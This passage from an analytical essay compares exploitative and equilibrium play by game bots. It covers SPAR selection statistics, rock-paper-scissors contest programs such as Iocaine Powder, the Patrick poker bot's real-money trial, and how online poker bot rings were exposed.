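Given these results, there is a 0.15% chance that the player has already stopped and relied on the strategy. An opponent who sees the results can calculate K and S but doesn't know U.

The cap keeps a long run of old wins from counting in favor of a strategy that the opponent has since repaired. Once the win probability is at or below q, K + S doesn't rise on average, so any further growth in S must on average come out of the remaining K, which is at most κ. Lyu and Xu set κ low enough to allow for the game in which the repair happens, so S grows by at most ε on average from then on. Because U is uniform, the chance of a wrong selection is also at most ε.

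### What private timing costs

SPAR needs a number of practice games of the order of

q(1 − q) / (εd²)

For q = 0.6, d = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this expression is 1,920. Against opponents who never adapt, where ln(1/ε) replaces 1/ε, it is about 290. Reducing ε to 1% raises the first figure to 9,600 but the second only to about 440.

These figures omit constants, so they show how the budget grows, not how many games a player should plan for. Lyu and Xu's proofs put the smallest sufficient budget in the 1,920 example between 120 and 102,400 games. With the settings that give the upper figure, a strategy that kept winning 65% of its games would pass after about 4,400 games on average.

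The strategy's advantage also has to last for a number of games of the same order. In the example, again ignoring constants, this requires that the opponent reduce the win probability by no more than about 0.003 percentage points per game. If the opponent can learn much faster than that, no rule is both reliable and useful. In poker, 1,920 tests of a situation that arises once in 20 hands would take 38,400 hands, so an exploiter will usually have to act on weaker evidence and limit its losses another way, such as by capping its exploitability.

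The impossibility result assumes an unusually capable opponent who knows the player's rule and can repair a weakness at exactly the right moment. SPAR's guarantee also assumes, in the player's favor, that a repaired weakness stays repaired while the player keeps using the same strategy. That assumption fails if the opponent reopens the weakness as bait.

Lyu and Xu also ran simulations, but these give little evidence about the value of secrecy. In one, a strategy's win probability started at 65%, then dropped to 62% after 100 wins and to 50% after 100,000, with a target of 60%. SPAR correctly selected the strategy in 97% of runs, the secret-block method in 50%, and an ordinary likelihood-ratio test with a public stopping rule in 53%. The ordinary test never selected a failed strategy, but it did worse than SPAR because it was set to detect a win probability of 65% and so abstained too often.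 The simulated opponent weakened the strategy on a fixed schedule and didn't try to catch the player as it stopped.

### Replays against an adaptive bot

Lyu and Xu also tried their method in rock-paper-scissors, using recorded matches between 21 people and an adaptive bot from Brockbank and Vul's experiments. The bot counts how often the player repeats their last throw, switches to the throw that beats it, or switches to the one that loses to it. It predicts the most frequent of these choices and plays the counter, guessing at random if the counts are tied.

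Each replay starts from the person's last throw and the bot's counts after round 100. A program then takes over from the person, with the three choices as its candidate strategies. It screens them in short trials, which get longer if none passes, and runs SPAR on the first that passes. The goal is to find a strategy that still meets the target when the program stops.

| Rounds available | Correct selections, screening plus SPAR | Correct selections, likelihood-ratio test |
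|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.81% | 4.76% |
| 200 | 1.55% | 0% |

These results are for a target of 0.55 and an error tolerance of 5%. The method with SPAR made more correct selections than the three alternatives at every target from 0.50 to 0.60, but the success rates are very low. With 80 rounds, it made a correct selection in fewer than one in ten replays.

More rounds made things worse because the first trial then lasted 32 rounds instead of two, which gave the bot more time to learn. Suppose the bot has counted 40 uses of the most frequent choice and 30 of the choice that currently beats the bot. The program can win ten rounds with the second choice before the counts are level and the advantage disappears. Each round adds at most five percentage points to the chance that SPAR has selected a given strategy, so even without screening, the chance that it would select this one within those ten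 rounds is at most 50%.

A player who knows the bot's rule can skip all of this, simulate the bot as with the deterministic learners described earlier, and win every round in which the counts aren't tied.

### Iocaine Powder and the programming contests

Programmers dealt with the same problem in two international rock-paper-scissors contests, held in September 1999 and July 2000 (International Computer Games Association, *Roshambo*). According to *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma, 2019), every program played every other in matches of 1,000 rounds, and a match counted as a tie if the final margin was 50 or less. One ranking added up the margins and another counted matches won.

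Billings (2000), who organised the contests, also entered deliberately exploitable "dummy bots" in the first one. A purely random program would tie about 95% of its matches, whether it faced a dummy bot or the strongest entry. To finish near the top, a program had to exploit the weak players without becoming easy for the strong ones to exploit.

Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first contest. According to contest commentary quoted by Boing Boing (2002), it won all 25 runs of the open tournament. It also finished first in all six sets of 25 tournaments in the "Best of the Best" event.

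Iocaine Powder combined several predictors, including ones that searched the match history for earlier sequences like the latest one. It also second-guessed its opponent, using the nested reasoning described earlier. If a predictor forecasts rock, the program can throw paper, or rock against an opponent who expects that paper, or scissors against one who expects that rock. One more step leads back to paper, so there are only three options, however far the reasoning continues. The program can also apply the same predictor to its own past throws to estimate what the opponent expects, which gives three more options and a total of six for each predictor, as *Rock paper scissors algorithms* explains. Iocaine Powder tracked which options were performing best and switched between them, so it didn't have to decide in advance how many steps ahead its opponent was thinking.

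This makes a program harder to predict, but it doesn't keep the timing of its changes secret. If a program always plays the option with the best record, an opponent with its source code can run a copy and work out the next throw. Iocaine Powder still finished third in the second contest, even though its code was already public and entrants could practise against the previous winners. The winner, Greenberg, was a direct descendant of Iocaine Powder and appears to have used the same ideas. MemBot, which had won a separate contest for very small programs, came fourth.

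Iocaine Powder could have finished third by beating weak entries and only breaking even against strong ones, so its rank doesn't show that it withstood counter-exploitation. But publishing the code evidently didn't make the program easy for most entrants to beat. In an online contest that began in 2011, a very similar program with more levels of second-guessing was still ranked second when Bédard-Couture and Kharma wrote their paper.

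Their own program finished second in a test against leading entries from that contest. It breeds a population of prediction rules during the match and uses random play as a defence. It plays the first 100 rounds at random, then follows its best set of rules only while that set's accuracy score is above 0.75. Three correct predictions in a row are enough to raise a new set above that level, and one wrong prediction drops any set to 0.6 or lower. This scoring limits how long the program follows a failing set, but it also gives a deceiver a clue about when the program is likely to act on its predictions.

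### What unpredictability can't do

Random switching gives up profit. If the agent that waits for rocks has a 1 in 100 chance of switching after each rock, instead of 1 in 10, the deceiver's gain over 1,000 rounds falls from about 50 units to about 5. But against a player who always throws rock, the agent wastes about 100 rounds before switching, instead of ten.

Secret switching also doesn't protect an exploitable average. Suppose an agent spends half its time throwing paper and half playing equilibrium, and changes over at moments that nobody can predict. An opponent who always throws scissors still wins an average of 0.5 per round, as in the earlier mixing example, without knowing which phase it is in. In general, if an agent uses strategy x₁ for a share w of the match and x₂ for the rest, regardless of what the opponent does, its average payoff against a fixed reply y is

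w × u(x₁, y) + (1 − w) × u(x₂, y)

The agent would earn the same by mixing the two strategies in fixed proportions every round, and the opponent would only have to learn those proportions.

An agent that uses every throw equally often overall can still be exploited if each phase lasts long enough to recognise. Suppose an agent repeats its last throw but, with probability h before each round, switches to one of the other two at random. It uses every throw a third of the time, and its switches are secret. But an opponent who always plays the throw that beats the agent's last one wins an average of 1 − 3h/2 per round, which is 0.85 at h = 0.1. The opponent's edge disappears only at h = 2/3, when each throw is equally likely in every round and the agent is playing the equilibrium strategy.

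The same limits apply to random variation in a poker bot such as Patrick. If balanced play would bluff half the time in some situation, a bot that bluffs 60% of the time on some days and 70% on others bluffs too often every day. An opponent can profit by calling more, without working out which rate the bot is using that day.

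## What do bots deployed in online poker show?

Patrick combines several of the methods described so far, and it has played strangers for real money. Its developers, Andrew Paterson and Carl Sanders, ran it at 888poker from 1 January to 26 February 2023. It played six-handed no-limit hold'em with blinds of one and two cents, the lowest stakes available, which they chose to limit the harm to other players. The format was fast-fold, in which a player who folds moves straight to a new table and a new hand. Patrick played 64,267 hands against 7,159 opponents, with the results that *Playing the Player* reports:

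| | bb/100 |
|---|---|
| Winnings before rake | +13.8 |
| Rake | −10.8 |
| Winnings after rake | +3.0 |
| Rakeback (a partial refund of the rake) | +0.7 |
| Net result | +3.7 |

The net profit was $47.81. The rake took more than three-quarters of what Patrick won from other players. The average player in these games lost 13.0 bb/100 after rake, and most of that loss was also rake, because the players as a group break even before rake.

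### How Patrick chooses an action

One part of Patrick reads the screen and operates the mouse, and another applies the rules of the game. The strategy comes from several modules:

- The General Algorithm plays sound basic poker. The worse the price of a call and the heavier the betting, the stronger the hand it needs to continue. If betting and checking look about equally good, it picks one at random.
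- The Hand Approach Algorithm varies the style a little from hand to hand. On rare occasions it switches to a much looser and more aggressive style, or imitates someone who is playing recklessly after a run of bad luck.
- Ranges estimates which cards an opponent holds. It starts with the hands that this type of player would usually play, then reweights them after each action.
- Search and Destroy profiles opponents. It sorts them into types by how many hands they play and how aggressively they bet, then looks for particular habits to attack. If someone folds to 80% of second bets on the turn (the fourth shared card), it recommends that bet whatever Patrick holds.
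- The Lawnmower models what an opponent is likely to think Patrick holds, and looks for a misleading way to play the hand.

A final module, the Master Algorithm, weighs the recommendations. In the developers' example, Patrick has an unbeatable hand against several players. The General Algorithm recommends calling, to keep everyone in the pot. Search and Destroy classifies the player who bet as a "whale", a very loose and weak player who will probably call a raise. Patrick raises, because the Master Algorithm gives priority to exploiting a specific, profitable weakness.

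After a showdown, Patrick replays the hand with the opponent's cards known and checks its earlier predictions, making a small adjustment where they were right and a larger one where they were wrong. It learns from these checks rather than from its winnings, which are a very slow signal. However, Patrick profiles each opponent on their entire history, so it would probably be slow to detect a change in a player's style.

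### What the trial supports

Paterson and Sanders say their results are accurate to within about 2 bb/100, but they don't show how they calculated this. They also report that results over 10,000-hand segments varied by as much as 18 bb/100. If that is the gap between the best and worst of the trial's six full segments, the standard deviation per hand was about 7 big blinds, since the range of six random draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations. The standard error for the whole trial would then be about 2.8 bb/100, and the 95% margin about 5.5. With the 9 big blinds assumed earlier for no-limit games, the standard error would be about 3.6 and the margin about 7.

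| Result | bb/100 | Standard errors above zero (σ = 7.1) | Standard errors above zero (σ = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rake | +13.8 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| After rake | +3.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Net result | +3.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Patrick almost certainly played better than its opponents, but it is still unclear whether it can beat the rake in the long run. A player who only breaks even after costs would do at least this well in 9% to 15% of such trials. If Patrick's true net win rate were 3.7 bb/100, it would have to play roughly 150,000 to 240,000 hands for that rate to be two standard errors above zero. The developers suggest 200,000 hands or more for greater confidence. They call Patrick's performance statistically significant, which is true of its 16 bb/100 lead over the average player but not of its profit.

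Patrick was unlucky in all-in pots, so that kind of luck didn't produce its profit, though other kinds of luck may have contributed. If it had received its expected share of each all-in pot, based on the odds when the money went in, it would have won 4.4 bb/100 after rake instead of 3.0.

The trial can't show which modules earned the money, because Patrick never played without its adaptive or random parts. The General Algorithm alone might have done nearly as well. The developers could have tested a module by switching it on for a random half of the hands, but they would have needed about 320,000 hands to detect a contribution of 5 bb/100.

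Their main claim is that exploiting people earns more than playing an unexploitable strategy. Testing this would have required running an equilibrium-style program in the same games, which they didn't do. Their criticism of such programs also misstates the length of Libratus's match as 10,000 hands, when it was 120,000.

The hand they analyse in most detail is a poor test of Patrick's hand-reading. Patrick held two nines, and the first three shared cards were 9-5-2. The opponent, a whale, bet, called Patrick's raise, then went all-in when another two appeared. Patrick's model had shifted its estimate towards strong hands and draws, including 4-3, which the whale turned out to have. But Patrick had a full house by then, which only a pair of twos could beat, so any competent player would have called.

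### Could anyone have learned Patrick's play?

Patrick faced up to five opponents in each hand, or about 321,000 encounters in all, an average of 45 hands per opponent. A situation that arises once in 20 hands would come up about twice in 45 hands. By the earlier arithmetic, detecting even a 20-point deviation in that situation takes about 750 hands. Fast-fold also makes learning harder, because a player who folds leaves the table and doesn't see how the hand ends.

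Regulars play far more than most opponents, so they would have met Patrick more often than the average. If 5% of the opponents accounted for half of the encounters, each of them would have met Patrick in about 450 hands, which is still too few to detect anything but a blatant pattern. A single opponent is therefore unlikely to have learned enough to counter-exploit Patrick, whether or not Patrick varied its play.

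Patrick had the same difficulty learning about them. After 45 hands, an estimate that someone plays 30% of their hands has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is enough to tell a whale from a very cautious player, but finer habits take much longer to measure. If a player faces a second bet on the turn once in 50 hands, Patrick would need about 800 hands to establish that they fold to it 80% of the time rather than 50%. Against most of its opponents, then, Patrick was probably choosing among prepared responses to a few broad types of player. It may have known the regulars much better, particularly if it had records from before the trial.

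Opponents who pool their records can detect deviations more easily. With all 64,267 hands, they could detect a deviation of 5 points in a situation that arises once in 20 hands, which takes about 12,000 hands. Large collections of poker hands exist. *Beyond Chance* (2015), a study of skill in online poker, used 456 million player-hand observations from real-money games. Patrick's developers have also published its hand histories, so anyone expecting to play against it again could study them first.

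A program can make pooling information less useful by playing differently against different people. The University of Alberta's Polaris did this in its 2008 match against human players. *The Second Man-Machine* explains that Polaris identified which common strategy each person was using and switched to a counter-strategy. The humans found it harder to adjust during a session and to compare notes afterward.

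### Simpler bots

The Alberta group had tested programs against the online public since the 1990s, first Loki and then its successor, Poki, which modelled its opponents with statistics and neural networks. Billings charts Poki's results at the introductory level of a poker server on Internet Relay Chat, an early chat network, and in a web applet. These games used play money, which people risk more freely than their own, so the results are a weak guide to what a bot could earn. Most opponents on a public server also haven't prepared for the program they face, whereas Anti-Poki specifically targeted Poki and beat it easily.

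Matt Mazur's bot came much closer to playing a fixed strategy for money. In 2007 and 2008 it played two-player sit-and-go tournaments, which start as soon as enough players have joined, with entry fees of $2 to $11. Mazur, in *Burning Bridges and Getting Banned From Full Tilt Poker*, explains how it acted before the flop (the first three shared cards):

1. It put the smaller of the two players' stacks into one of six size groups.
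2. It reduced the betting so far to a short code that ignored the size of raises.
3. It classified the opponent's style, for example as loose and aggressive or as a calling station.
4. It looked up its cards in a table for that combination. With a king and a five of different suits, one table told it to raise 80% of the time and call 20%.

The tables covered about 90% of decisions before the flop, and special rules handled the rest, such as how to play against someone who goes all-in every hand. Mazur included the randomness partly to fool observant opponents. He did most of the adapting himself, by watching the program play for hours at a time, taking notes and rewriting the tables after the session. The program reportedly made $480 over 500 games in its last month, or about a dollar a game. PokerStars closed the account in October 2008.

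The developer of PokerPirate, another sit-and-go bot, also relied on simple rules. According to *Exploiting the sit-and-go*, these tournaments offer many chances to exploit opponents in fairly mechanical ways. Despite the 10% fee the house adds, a good player can make a profit of 10% to 15% over thousands of games.

These successes are not typical. By 2011, Shanky Technologies had sold 5,000 copies of a poker bot that let customers program their own style of play. But Darse Billings, then a consultant to PokerStars and Full Tilt, said that over 90% of bots were losing money (Dance, 2011, *Poker Bots Invade Online Gambling*). Developers may also be more inclined to write about a bot that wins, so their accounts probably make simple rules look more profitable than they usually are.

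### Bot rings and their shared statistics

A bot ring runs many accounts, often with the same software. If the strategy is fixed, the accounts will have nearly the same statistics, and this has exposed some of them.

The best-documented case is from PokerStars in July 2010. A player on the Two Plus Two forum pointed out that three accounts played alike and moved down in stakes at about the same time. PokerTableRatings, a site that collected results from millions of players, then compared 28 statistics and found ten matching accounts. It also treated six of the statistics as coordinates and measured the distance between players with at least 100,000 hands that year. *Poker Bot Cheating Ring Uncovered at PokerStars!* (2010) reports that the suspected bots were at most 2.39 apart, while the nearest other player was 32.94 from the bot used as a baseline.

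These bots also had a fixed weakness. When they were in the big blind in an unraised pot and everyone checked on the flop, they always bet. Sometimes they went all-in, but if they bet less and an opponent called or raised, they folded to any further aggression. An opponent who knew this could take the pot with any cards.

The bots still made money. The Royal Flush Club's *Robots playing at Poker Stars* (2010), a hobby blog, reports that they won over $57,000 in about 8 million hands. They played with big blinds between $0.50 and $2, so their win rate was between 0.4 and 1.4 bb/100. Losing one 2-big-blind bet of this kind to a raise every 100 hands would have cost them 2 bb/100, more than their whole profit. Evidently too few opponents knew about the weakness, or it came up too rarely to matter.

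Dance describes how Bryan Taylor, a professional, became suspicious of three frequent opponents because they played too much alike. Taylor reported them to PokerStars, which found ten bots and returned more than $57,000 to players who had lost to them. In TechRadar's *How to profit from online poker bots*, a player called Trebek searched several weeks of recorded games for weak opponents and found three accounts that matched on dozens of statistics and played longer hours than anyone else on the site. The article gives no evidence that Trebek or anyone else won money from them, despite its title.

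The more recent case at WPT Global was much larger. In June 2025, a forum user called bob19123 reported identifying more than 130 suspected bot accounts over four months. According to Brzozowski (2025), in *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy*, the site eventually banned many of them and confiscated their funds. It paid bob19123 a reward of about $3.85 per bot, or roughly $500 in all, but did not refund the player's own losses. The case shows that a player can recognise many bots and still lose to them. Brzozowski doesn't explain what exposed the bots, so the account isn't evidence for or against the idea that shared statistics did.

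None of these cases documents a regular who profited from a bot's fixed habits. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because players have more reason to report a bot they lose to than one they profit from. But the known rings stopped playing because sites closed their accounts, and there is no sign that opponents had learned to beat them first.

An individual opponent also has little to gain from studying a bot. In Sweden, more than 25,000 players who had faced a bot on the state-owned site Svenska Spel from 2013 onward received about $450,000 in refunds, an average of at most $18 each. Card Player's *Swedish Court Overturns Poker Bot Convictions* reports that an appeal court later overturned the fraud convictions of the five people behind the bot, partly because nobody had proved that it harmed the players or made a profit. At 888poker, where Patrick played, the average refund for 2023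 was larger, at about $89. Pilkington (2024), in *Latest Gambling News*, reports that the site closed 161 accounts and returned $362,893 to 4,068 customers.

Sites have much more data than any one opponent, because they hold every hand an account has played and can compare accounts with each other. They also investigate reports from players. 888poker told PokerNews that it consults specialists in analysing hand histories (*Top Stories of 2024 #3*). Even so, identifying a bot with confidence takes many hands, and the Bloomberg journalist Kit Chellel concluded after a year of research that no site can keep bots out entirely.

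### The Siberian group behind Deeplay

Chellel's 2024 research describes a group of Russian students who built what may be the most successful poker bots. Their software, which they called "the brain", beat programs from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in the computer poker competitions of 2012 and 2013, according to Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots*. PokerNews' *Behind the Curtain*, an interview with Chellel, adds that by 2012 the group was using the software profitably on every major poker site.

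At first the students and a few friends ran the bots themselves. They then franchised the operation, letting partners run bot farms in exchange for a share of the winnings, and became known as Bot Farm Corporation. Sites began to use detection technology after customers complained, and the group kept revising its software in response. Eventually it dropped the franchise and sold the bots to anyone.

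In 2020 a new company, Deeplay, began supplying bots to poker operators rather than to players. Operators, particularly private online clubs, use these "liquidity bots" to keep tables busy when too few people are playing. This changed what counts as good play, because a bot that won as much as possible from the weakest players would drive away the operator's customers. Deeplay says on its website that its robots use different strategies to maintain balance in the game, so that non-professional players lose less and stay longer.

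Neither Bloomberg's podcast nor the PokerNews interview gives a total for the group's earnings. For scale, SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?* describes data leaked from a large bot ring in 2020. The leak covered only part of the operation, but it showed $3 million in winnings and $675,000 in rakeback from 60,000 sessions on 50 sites. That is about $61 per session, with almost a fifth from rakeback, a share similar to Patrick's. SEON sells fraud-prevention software, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious. This ring may also have had no connection with the Siberian group.

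The story is only limited evidence about exploitative play. The accounts don't explain how far the brain adapted to individual opponents. Chellel told PokerNews that software that can play "basically unbeatable poker" is no longer hard to use, and that the difficult part is running bots as a lasting business. If he is right, equilibrium-style play can also make money from the public, which weakens the claim by Patrick's developers that a bot has to exploit people to win. The group kept changing its software, but it was responding to the sites' security staff at least as much as to opponents.

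### When can a fixed exploit last?

Professional players disagree less about exploitation than the debate over bots might suggest. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* describes a tournament player who has been trained to fold in such a spot but has noticed over many hours that this opponent bets too much with mediocre hands, so calling may be better. The case for calling depends on long observation of one opponent, which Patrick rarely had.

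Poker coach Jonathan Little (2024) writes in *Playing Like A Robot* that a player could once win with decent starting hands, good reads and well-chosen bluffs. For today's toughest games, he recommends playing "as close to a robot as possible". Strong opponents make fewer mistakes to exploit and are quicker to punish anyone who tries. Patrick's developers caution that their results come from the lowest stakes and may not carry over to higher ones, where players are more skilled and more alike.

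An exploiter at low stakes may not need to adapt. If it meets thousands of weak opponents for a few dozen hands each, it can target the mistakes that most of them share, and few will stay long enough to learn its strategy. New players keep replacing the ones who do. The PokerStars ring is good evidence for this because its bots stayed profitable over millions of hands despite an obvious weakness. Mazur's tables and PokerPirate's mechanical rules also suggest this, although Mazur's bot adjusted to an opponent's general style.

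How long such an exploit lasts depends on the share of hands it plays against informed opponents. As in the earlier calculations, an exploit that gains g per hand against uninformed opponents and loses l per hand against informed ones breaks even when that share is g/(g + l). This is 37.5% for the Kuhn strategy that bluffs the nit and about 75% for the robust response to A80.

The share of hands matters more than the share of opponents, because regulars play so many hands. If 5% of players account for half of the exploiter's encounters and all of them learn its strategy, the informed share is 50%. The Kuhn strategy would then lose money even though 95% of its opponents had learned nothing, while the robust response would still be ahead.

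The rake reduces how often a bot can face informed opponents without losing money overall. If a bot won 13.8 bb/100 from uninformed opponents, as Patrick did on average, and lost 10 bb/100 to informed ones, it could play 58% of its hands against informed opponents and break even before rake. After Patrick's rake and rakeback, the limit would be about 16%.
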